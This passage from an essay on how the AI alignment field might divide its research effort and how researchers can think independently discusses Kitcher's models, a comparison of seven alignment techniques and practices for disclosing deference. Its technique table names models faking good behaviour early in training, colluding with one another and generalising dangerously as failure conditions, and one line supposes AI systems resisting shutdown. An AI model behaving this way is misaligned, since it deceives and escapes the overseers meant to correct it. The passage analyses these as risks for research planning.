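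The second half considers researchers who each have a favourite approach. Each tries her favourite with probability 1/*n* and otherwise uses whatever has done best so far. A researcher working alone may never try the best approach, because it may not be her favourite. But if every approach is somebody's favourite and the researchers share their results, the best one is sure to be tried enough to be judged fairly, and everyone eventually adopts it. The researchers aren't dogmatic, since they spend most of their time on the approach that looks best and only make sure that their favourites are never abandoned.

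Good individual reasoning doesn't always conflict with what the group needs. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that if each person's method would succeed however foolish her neighbours were, a group of such people succeeds too. The theorems concern what happens after unlimited time, which alignment researchers don't have. But they do undermine the common inference that if deferring to the best-informed person makes each researcher more accurate, a field of people who all defer will be more accurate too.

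### Which alignment techniques fail together?

A field that wants to spread its risk needs to know whether its approaches have the same weaknesses. This also matters to AI developers, who increasingly plan to use several safety techniques at once in case one fails. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together about once in ten billion uses. If they fail under exactly the same conditions, all ten will fail together 10% of the time.

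Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a paper first posted in October 2025, compare seven techniques:

- **RLHF** trains a model on human ratings of its answers.
- **RLAIF** uses ratings from another AI, which follows written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training** has a strong model learn from a weaker supervisor.
- **Debate** has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
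- **Representation engineering** finds a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty and adjusts them.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals to pursue.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains the AIs on the combined results.

Dung and Mai then ask which of seven conditions could make each technique fail. Developers may find the technique too burdensome to adopt. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Models may learn early in training to fake good behaviour. Models may collude with one another. Training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, may make it behave badly in general (emergent misalignment). Judging an answer may be about as hard as producing it. Finally, a model may behave well in training but generalise dangerously to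 new situations.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
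| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means the condition could defeat the technique. The three techniques that take the fewest resources to adopt have nearly identical rows, because they all adjust a pretrained model using feedback on its answers. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those weaknesses but take far more resources. The row for iterated amplification is probably too favourable, since Dung and Mai write elsewhere in the paper that it is vulnerable to deception and collusion.

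Suppose each condition in the table has a 20% chance of arising, independently of the others, and always defeats a technique that is vulnerable to it. RLAIF then works 26% of the time. Adding weak-to-strong training doesn't raise the chance that at least one technique works, because the two are vulnerable to exactly the same conditions. Representation engineering alone works 64% of the time, and adding RLAIF doesn't improve that. Adding debate instead raises the chance that at least one works to 71%, because debate resists early deception. Pairing representation engineering with Scientist AI raises it to between 82% and 93%, depending on how the table's question marks are resolved.

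A technique's value to the field depends on what everyone else is working on. Debate has far more weaknesses than representation engineering, but it complements representation engineering better than RLAIF does. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with current training methods, and suggest that publicly funded projects pursue expensive approaches such as Scientist AI, which competing companies are unlikely to pay for. They also want the field to keep some methods in reserve. For example, if AI systems begin to resist being shut down, it would help to have a tested way of training systems that don't.

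The table rests on two researchers' reading of the literature. They call their analysis exploratory, and some entries are debatable. For instance, they give representation engineering a "no" for capability jumps because they expect it to find the relevant circuits in a model of any ability, but nobody has tested this. Two techniques might also interfere with each other. But a funder could make such a table for the projects she supports, ask critics of each project to fill in its row, and notice when a new proposal shares the weaknesses of everything else she funds.

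### What changes when the field is small?

With the two approaches in the first example, a small field shouldn't divide its people at all. If failures are independent, splitting improves the chance of success only when there are nearly 30 researchers. With 20, putting everyone on the first approach gives a 32% chance of success, while moving five of them to the second lowers it to 30%. Each person still adds so much to the first approach's chance of success that moving anyone to the second lowers the overall chance.

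Minimum team sizes strengthen the case for concentrating. Kitcher also considers approaches that achieve little until enough people have joined:

$$p(n) = p\,(3x^2 - 2x^3)$$

Here *x* is the number of people on a team divided by the size of a full team, and extra people beyond a full team add nothing. Suppose there are five independent approaches, each with a 30% chance of success if it has a full team of 20. A field of 20 people has a 30% chance if they all work on one approach. If it puts four people on each, each team has about a 3% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 15%. A field of 100 people does better to split up, because five full teams give it an 83% chance of at least one success.

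If the first few people on each approach make the most difference, as in the first model, even the field of 20 should spread out. Five teams of four would have a 24% chance, compared with 19% for one team of 20. Whether a small field should spread out therefore depends on what its approaches need. One mathematician can make progress on a theory of idealised agents, and a student can test a probe on an open model, but a new way of training large models may need engineers and a lot of computing power before it produces anything. Funders could support many small projects and only a few large ones, each at a workable size.

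It is also hard to leave a crowded approach when the alternative needs a full team. If 100 people work on one approach and another needs 20, anyone who switches alone will probably accomplish nothing. Kitcher's answer is for people to move together. A laboratory head who takes ten people along can give the new approach a real chance, so Kitcher thinks some local autocracy can make a science more flexible. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction this way.

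Deadlines make a field smaller in effect. If progress depends on total working hours, 100 people with a fifth of the time can do only as much as 20 people with all of it, and should concentrate for the same reasons. Kitcher's model of choosing between two theories supports this. Suppose one theory is 60% likely to be true and its rival 40%. Committing everyone to the first brings a benefit *u* if it is true and an equal loss if it is false, so committing is worth 0.6*u* − 0.4*u* = 0.2*u* on average. If people work on both and only the true theory overcomes its problems, the field learns which is right but has made less progress with it. If that outcome is worth half of *u*, dividing the field is better when the outcome's chance is above 40%. If the first theory is 90% likely to be true, committing is worth 0.8*u*, which is more than dividing could be worth even if it were certain to succeed.

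Adding people doesn't speed up some research, so an approach that needs eight years is only worth starting early. This favours spreading researchers across approaches at first and concentrating them later, when experiments have weakened the case for some approaches or a dangerous system is close. The field would need to agree in advance which results should make people switch, because teams that have spent years on a method will find reasons to continue.

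Duplicated effort also does more harm in a small field. Five groups that unknowingly run the same experiment have wasted most of their time, and a shared list of projects would prevent that. Deliberate replication is useful, though, because so few alignment claims seem to get an independent check. If 100 people work on one approach, a few of them may do more good by re-testing its main results than by extending them.

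In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) argues that how scientists divide up depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. When a field relies on a few funders, a dominant one can come close to being Kitcher's ruler. It can see that nobody is working on an approach, pay for a full team, and spare researchers the career risk of working on it alone. But unlike Kitcher's ruler, who never misjudges a theory's merits, a real funder has to guess, and its mistakes affect every project it supports.

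Several funders with different judgement would spread that risk, as Kuhn's scientists do, and so would a more varied panel of reviewers. Daoust (2022), in *Optimizing Individual and Collective Reliability*, gives an example in which five people vote on yes-or-no questions. Ordinary questions make up 65% of the total. Ordinary members are right on 99% of these but only half of the rest, while "erratic" members are right on only 10% of the ordinary questions but 90% of the rest. Overall, an ordinary member is right 82% of the time and an erratic one 38%. Yet a panel of five ordinary members is right 82.5% of the time, while one with three ordinary and two erratic members is right 91% of the time.

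Daoust applies this to reviewers who screen grant proposals. A reviewer who is usually wrong may still be worth keeping if she recognises good proposals that everyone else rejects. The numbers are extreme, and a funder who knew which proposals needed the erratic reviewers could just send those proposals to them. A funder could also easily mistake a merely bad reviewer for a useful one, so it would have to record which unusual recommendations turned out well.

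All these calculations assume that the prospects of each approach are known. Kitcher admits that real scientists have only a rough sense of whether an approach has too many people or too few. The project *Division of Cognitive Labor* treats approaches as points on a landscape, and researchers discover how good each one is only by exploring it. That is closer to alignment, where there may be only five approaches mainly because nobody has thought of a sixth. Such a field should leave some people free to look for new approaches, even if nobody can yet estimate how likely those approaches are to succeed.

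AI agents may make the shortage of people matter less. If they can do much of the experimental work, a field of 100 researchers could run full-sized projects on approaches that would once have had one or two people each. But the extra labour may go into the same few ideas unless people start the agents in different directions, as Wen and colleagues did.

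## How can a researcher think independently without ignoring others?

When researchers in a field are divided among rival approaches, some of them will work for years on an approach they expect to fail. A newcomer who thinks interpretability has a 20% chance of working on far more capable systems may still be the right person to join that research. But to do so sensibly, and to explain her choice honestly to a funder, she has to separate her belief about whether an approach will succeed from her decision to work on it.

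### Working on an idea without believing it

In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. In the context of acceptance, scientists decide which theory to treat as true, for example when they judge whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer. In the context of pursuit, they decide which theory to work on. According to *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025), Laudan mainly wanted to explain how anyone could reasonably take up a new theory when new theories have usually passed fewer tests than their established rivals.

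Laudan's rule was to accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems and to pursue the one that is solving them fastest. The rule is hard to apply because people count problems differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* notes that the planets could count as one problem or eight. An approach may also solve problems quickly because they are easy. Researchers got steadily better at making sparse autoencoders copy a model's activity, but linear probes still detect harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders do.

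Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, would instead weigh what a project could teach and how likely it is to succeed against its cost. Some projects are attractive because they will teach a lot whatever happens. Before 2012, for example, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether or not it found the Higgs boson. A fair test of a popular alignment method is attractive for the same reason, since people can change their plans if the method fails and have a better reason to rely on it if it passes.

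*Rational Endorsement* (Fleisher, 2018) describes the attitude of someone who commits to a theory for such reasons. Fleisher's example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies the brightly coloured Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use them to signal to one another. Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely, but she takes up the signalling theory because few people are working on it. She defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true, but outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

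Fleisher calls this "endorsement". Ellie argues for the theory, reasons from it, plans her research around it and doesn't abandon it at the first bad result. He compares endorsing to guessing, because a person may sensibly guess an answer she thinks is unlikely, but not one she knows is wrong. Ellie's reasons for endorsing a theory can include facts that aren't evidence for it. For example, if nobody else is working on a theory, that may be a good reason to work on it, even though it is also a slight reason to doubt it.

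Kitcher and Strevens relied on the desire for prizes to draw scientists to neglected approaches. Fleisher objects that someone who cares only about the truth should be able to make the same choice for good reasons. He proposes that she value her marginal contribution, or how much she would add to a project's chance of success. Kitcher had considered a similar idea and dismissed it as redefining rationality. Whether or not this counts as rational, the newcomer can compare what she would add to a crowded approach and to an empty one without wanting a prize.

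Fleisher also thinks committed advocates help a field argue well. He cites a case study of the dispute over small, human-like skeletons found on the Indonesian island of Flores. Some scientists assign them to a new species, and others to modern humans with a growth disorder. The dispute led both sides to look for new evidence and re-examine old assumptions. This is only one case, and nobody knows what a less divided field would have found.

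### Is that honest, and can it last?

Suppose a researcher tells a conference that interpretability will let people detect deceptive models, then privately admits that she gives this a 40% chance. The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson considers this kind of commitment spineless, and other critics call it insincere.

Fleisher, in *A Defense of Endorsement*, replies that researchers make two kinds of claim. When they report an experiment, they expect people to take their word, so they should believe what they report. When they answer an open question in their field, they expect others to argue with them, and nobody who understands this is deceived. He accepts that outsiders may misunderstand, and says people should go by their actual probabilities when they bet, build things or advise on policy.

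This reply works better for research on moths than for research on alignment. The person who develops a monitor for deceptive behaviour may also advise her company on whether it is good enough to rely on, and officials and journalists can read much of the field's debate on public websites. She can assume in her research that the monitor works and still tell the company she puts the chance of that at 40%. She should state that number whenever her listeners might act on what she says.

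Jackson's *How Low Can You Go?* proposes instead that philosophers should believe their favourite theories with only middling or low confidence. That would make the conference speaker sincere, but it wouldn't change what she ought to tell her company, because her confidence would still be 40%.

Another philosopher, Zach Barnett, worries that endorsement hides how things look to the individual, because it already takes other people's opinions into account. He thinks people should advocate the view they lean towards when they set aside the fact that others disagree, which is close to an independent impression. In one of his examples, a team that always votes with its captain is right 80% of the time, but would be right about 98% of the time if its less reliable members all voted independently.

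The newcomer can satisfy both philosophers by separating her own estimate, her estimate after hearing her colleagues, and her reason for choosing a project. She might say that her own judgment gives interpretability a 20% chance of working, that she raises this to 50% after hearing her colleagues, and that she is working on it because a particular problem needs someone.

It may be harder to keep believing the low number. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, which assign people to a side at random. Debaters became more confident in the side they had to argue for, and their beliefs about the relevant facts shifted to match. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of debate and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

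The debaters had only 15 minutes to prepare. A researcher may defend her approach for years, and her reputation may come to depend on it, so she could persuade herself more thoroughly than they did. But she also sees experimental results that could correct her. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

Fleisher's account makes this risk worse because he deliberately makes commitments slow to change. Once a researcher has endorsed a theory, she values it more, so she may keep working on it even after its probability falls a long way. Unless she learns that the theory is false, Fleisher's account sets no clear point at which she should stop. Before she starts, she would do well to write down how probable she thinks the theory is and what result would make her abandon it, and to give a copy to a colleague who doesn't share her approach.

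### What a borrowed conclusion leaves out

So far, the arguments for thinking independently have mostly been about accuracy, either the researcher's or the field's. *Dangers of deference* (2022) lists other problems with deferring. The first is that researchers who adopt someone else's conclusion don't get the details that led to it.

Suppose the newcomer's supervisor gives a method a 60% chance of working on stronger systems. He thinks it can work only if those systems store concepts in a simple form. He considers that 75% likely, and if it's true, he gives the method an 80% chance. When a convincing experiment later shows that larger models store concepts in a complicated form, he immediately lowers his estimate to zero. The newcomer, who adopted the 60% without the reasoning behind it, may read about the same experiment without noticing that it affects the estimate.

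The missing detail also makes it harder to act. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of Bob, who asks an expert called Alice what to work on. Alice has a detailed idea of how AI could go wrong and what might prevent it, but she sums it up in one word, "robustness". Bob starts a project that makes neural networks robust in some way Alice didn't have in mind, and it turns out to be useless for alignment. Shah supposes that Bob has a 1% chance of making valuable progress this way, and a 50% chance if he instead works on limiting the side effects of AI systems, a problem he understands. Bob should then choose the problem he understands unless progress on robustness is more than 50 times as valuable, even if he thinks Alice is probably right about which matters more. Shah made up the numbers, and he adds that the answer may change if Alice can supervise Bob, since he could then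 ask her what she meant.

*Dangers of deference* also describes how deference can weaken motivation. Working on something is discouraging when one can't see the reasons for it, and people who are going to defer anyway have little reason to look for new information. People who defer may also adopt beliefs that nobody holds. For example, a supervisor might suggest sparse autoencoders because free tools make them suitable for a three-month project, and his student might wrongly conclude that he considers them the field's best hope. Funders who rely on reputation leave room for hype and fraud, especially if they trust people because others already do.

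These arguments are based on experience, not measurements. One commenter answered that delegating beliefs saves a huge amount of effort and probably makes people more accurate, provided they choose mainstream thinkers. What a person loses by deferring also depends on how they will use the belief. The newcomer loses almost nothing by trusting that a standard software library calculates correctly, but she needs to know why her supervisor expects an experiment to work, because she will have to change the experiment when it fails.

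Another commenter suggested that people who explore new ideas should mostly defer to others about what is worth investigating, not about the answer. When someone he trusts is confident of something surprising, he makes a note to look into what they studied, rather than adjusting his own model to match their conclusion. A newcomer who follows this advice can benefit from senior researchers' experience and still report her own opinion.

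If everyone lets the same few people decide which questions are worth investigating, a field can have many independent answers, but only to a narrow set of questions. A newcomer should probably keep some time for a question that nobody recommended.

### How much of a view does a researcher need?

Nanda considers four reasons for forming one's own view: having truer beliefs, keeping the community's thinking healthy, staying motivated and doing better research. Motivation matters most to him, followed by research quality. He doubts his own view would be more accurate than the average view of several smart people. He accepts that independent thinkers notice what others miss, but wouldn't spend more than 5% of his effort on helping the community this way.

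To show why a definite view helps research, he imagines ten good researchers who all believe different things. He should give each a 10% chance of being right, but he thinks he would achieve more by choosing one at random and adopting that person's whole approach. Concentrating on one approach is better only if results grow faster than the time spent on it, which is plausible when an approach takes a year to learn. If a tenth of his time produced a tenth of the results, he would do just as well on average by dividing his time among all ten.

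He tells newcomers that they can start work without a finished view, and that forming one resembles doing a PhD. He suggests spending perhaps 10% of one's time on high-level questions in the long run, and more when choosing a career. His favourite method is to ask researchers how, concretely, their work reduces the danger from AI, then repeat the answer in his own words so they can correct him. When he chooses whom to defer to, he asks whether the person would find out if they were wrong. He still relies heavily on other people's opinions for big decisions.

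In a later post, Nanda called inside views overrated. He predicted, without data, that someone who picked one of five leading alignment researchers at random and adopted all of that person's beliefs would be right more often than the vast majority of people who form their own views. He also argued that forming any view requires some deference to others. Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive, for example, requires understanding economics, computer hardware, international relations and deep learning, and he doubted that anyone is close to being an expert in all of them.

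He advised people to break a large claim into smaller ones, then break those down too, while marking the parts they are taking on trust. He also advised them to judge a researcher's argument only once they can explain all of it in a way that the researcher accepts.

Shah agreed that everyone defers about something. For example, he had his own view of a method that forecasts AI progress by comparing computers with the brain, but he relied on others for data on improvements in computer chips. He thought researchers should have their own views mainly because they need a detailed model to do good work, a reason he believed Nanda had overlooked. He also found it hard to imagine someone who understood a view well enough to predict how its holder would react to new evidence but couldn't evaluate the view. He warned that beginners usually break questions down badly.

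Nanda and Shah also learned in different ways. Nanda advises people to form views by doing things, while Shah formed his mostly through months of reading and thinking, along with conversations with other junior students.

Nanda accepted most of this for people who want to lead research, and said he had also been writing for people in policy and operations. He still thought someone can understand a view without being able to judge every step in it. For example, he could see why a person who expects AI to keep improving with more computing power would expect human-level AI soon, even though he couldn't judge the premise himself. That seems a good reason to put understanding first. A newcomer who can identify the step she is taking on trust knows what to ask about next, which she wouldn't know if she only agreed or disagreed with the conclusion.

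Reading widely isn't always enough. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022) is a first-person account by a data scientist in Finland who helped run a local effective altruism group. For several years she avoided the question of whether advanced AI was dangerous. She told herself she didn't know enough, then that she wasn't talented enough to work on it, and then that other risks were more likely. She became suspicious when she noticed she found a risk likely only if she knew nothing about the subject.

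Meanwhile, people in her group were deferring to her, even though she had no settled opinion about the danger. One told her he now took it less seriously because she worked in AI and didn't seem to think it was important.

She read two well-known books on the danger and took a course. She learned the vocabulary, and her friends' comments became more encouraging, but after each class she felt relieved that nobody had noticed anything. She realised that she had been talking as an "AI safety compatible" version of herself, and that new arguments changed only that version's opinions. She still couldn't work out why other people were convinced, and she was afraid of concluding that the danger didn't matter. She decided to look for more personal conversations where both people would say what they currently believed, without sending links or citing experts.

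This is one person's story, and she had met few professional alignment researchers. But it shows that people can seem like independent thinkers, even to themselves, because they have learned to discuss a subject the way a group does. A mentor who wants to know what newcomers think may have to make it safe for them to say they are confused.

In March 2026, another writer described a similar failure over AI timelines, or when very powerful AI will arrive. The forecasters all seemed smarter and better informed than the writer, who asked how to choose among them, and then how to choose a method for choosing. The writer half-seriously considered assigning each forecaster a face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result.

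The writer came to think that reasoning about whom to trust had let them feel rigorous without learning anything about AI. Someone told to "defer to the experts" still has to choose between a prediction market, Yudkowsky, and a typical professor who has spent twenty minutes on the question, and choosing well requires some knowledge of the subject. The writer now recommends learning the arguments, and deferring deliberately where that is still necessary.

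Rolling a die to choose among forecasts is a poor way to form a belief, because the average of several forecasts usually has a smaller error than one picked at random. Rolling a die is a better way to choose a project, as in Nanda's example of the ten researchers, because nobody can work on the average of ten approaches.

### Is a month of investigation worth it?

Nobody can investigate everything, so a researcher has to decide which borrowed beliefs to check. Suppose the newcomer has funding for 36 months and plans to spend all of it on interpretability. She could first spend a month investigating whether another direction would be better. She thinks there is a 20% chance that she would switch, and that switching would make each remaining month 30% more valuable on average. If *p* is the chance of switching, *g* the gain and *T* the number of months affected, the investigation is worth

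$$p \times g \times T = 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 35 = 2.1 \text{ months}$$

It takes her one month, so she should do it. If the gain were the same but the chance of switching were about 10%, the expected gain would only equal the month she spent.

The 30% has to be an average that includes switches that turn out to be mistakes. If three switches in four make her work 60% more valuable, and the fourth makes it 60% less valuable, the average gain is 30%. She can also use the calculation to decide when to stop. If a second month would add only five percentage points to her chance of switching, it would be worth about half a month (0.05 × 0.3 × 34), and she should defer on whatever she hasn't settled. If she would work on interpretability whether powerful AI was three years away or ten, investigating timelines is worth nothing for this decision.

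Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer argue in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that whether something is worth pursuing depends on who would pursue it and what their goals are. Whether something is worth investigating depends on the same things. The invented figures in this table illustrate how much the answer can vary, assuming each investigation takes one person a month.

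| Who investigates | Chance it changes the plan | Gain if it does (months of work) | Expected benefit (months of work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer choosing a direction | 20% | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Specialist thinking of leaving her field | 5% | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Grantmaker funding 20 people for a year | 5% | 48 | 2.4 |
| Lead of a team of eight, planning a year | 5% | 24 | 1.2 |

The specialist also has 35 months left after investigating, but she would need six of them to retrain. Even if the new field made her work 50% more valuable, she would gain only the equivalent of 29 × 1.5 − 35 = 8.5 months of her current work. She can reasonably take other people's word about distant fields. In her own field she can use what she learns without retraining, so a much smaller discovery would justify the time she spends investigating.

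The grantmaker has a strong reason to investigate even when she probably won't change her mind, because her decision affects 240 months of other people's work. She may also be able to pay someone better qualified to do it. The team lead should investigate while the team carries on. If all eight people stopped, the investigation would use nine months of work and be worth about 1.1 months.

The table leaves out the benefit to everyone else. Suppose the specialist publishes what she finds, and 20 colleagues who face a similar choice gain an average of a fifth of a month each. The investigation is then worth 4.4 months to the field, more than four times the time it takes, but she still loses more than half a month by doing it. Her colleagues are each in much the same position, so they may all wait for someone else to investigate.

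In *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, List and Pettit (2003) identify a related problem with Condorcet's theorem about majority votes. People who understand the theorem may stop behaving as it assumes. If the newcomer knows that the majority of a hundred independent researchers is very likely to be right, she can see that her own judgement will hardly affect the result, and she may stop putting effort into forming it. If all the researchers reason this way, their majority view is no longer worth following.

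It would be wasteful for all 21 researchers to spend a month on the same question, but the field needs a few of them to work on it separately and publish what they find. A funder could pay for those months, and members of a team could take turns.

### Saying when one is deferring

People who haven't investigated a question can at least avoid implying that they have. Benson-Tilsen, who blames much of the field's strategy on hidden deference, proposes ways to do this in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025).

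He first says that a person may be deferring if she thinks of an idea as belonging to someone, can't recall the arguments for it, or feels nervous about saying the opposite. He recommends that she then say she is deferring, so that she can explore the arguments without defending a conclusion she never worked out herself.

The newcomer should also say where she got the idea. If she reports that a monitoring method fails on large models and names the paper where she read it, someone who knows that the paper's analysis was faulty can tell her. Naming the source also keeps people from counting one person's evidence several times.

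When someone challenges a belief that a researcher has borrowed, Benson-Tilsen would let her refer the challenger to the person she trusts, say Carol. She might say that she hasn't studied the question, that Carol has answered her critics well so far, and that anyone who wants to change her mind should debate Carol. She can also explain what would make her stop trusting Carol, such as an obvious mistake or a history of convincing arguments that turned out to be wrong. This keeps her belief open to evidence she can judge.

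Finally, she should separate her own contribution from what she has taken from others. Anyone who adjusts a probability should also report the original. The newcomer might tell a funder: "I thought this had a 20% chance before I spoke to anyone. Now I think it's 50%, mostly because of one colleague who has run the experiments." The funder can then contact the colleague and combine the two original opinions.

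The strongest case is for reporting the original number, because people who exchange adjusted numbers can end up disagreeing for no good reason, as the newcomer and her colleague did. Experiments also support writing the number down early, since seeing other people's estimates changed the Zurich students' answers and arguing for a side shifted the debaters' views. Someone who tries to recall her first impression after a month of discussion may therefore get it wrong.

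The other practices are only proposals. Nobody appears to have tested whether a research group makes better decisions when its members say when they are deferring. Benson-Tilsen says he uses his own tools only "a bit", though he usually likes the result when he uses them more. He also never worked out how to make the newcomers he mentored see that they were picking up a consensus when they asked established researchers what to work on.

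Admitting to deference can also put a researcher at a disadvantage. A job applicant who says she chose interpretability because her supervisor did may lose out to one who repeats the supervisor's reasons as if they were her own. Benson-Tilsen wants people to treat original work as most admirable, open deference as respectable, and hidden deference as least respectable. Senior researchers could make open deference easier by being the first to admit when they haven't checked something, since they risk less by doing so. Grantmakers could ask all applicants which of their main assumptions they have checked and whom they are trusting for the rest, and make clear that "I'm deferring" is an acceptable answer.
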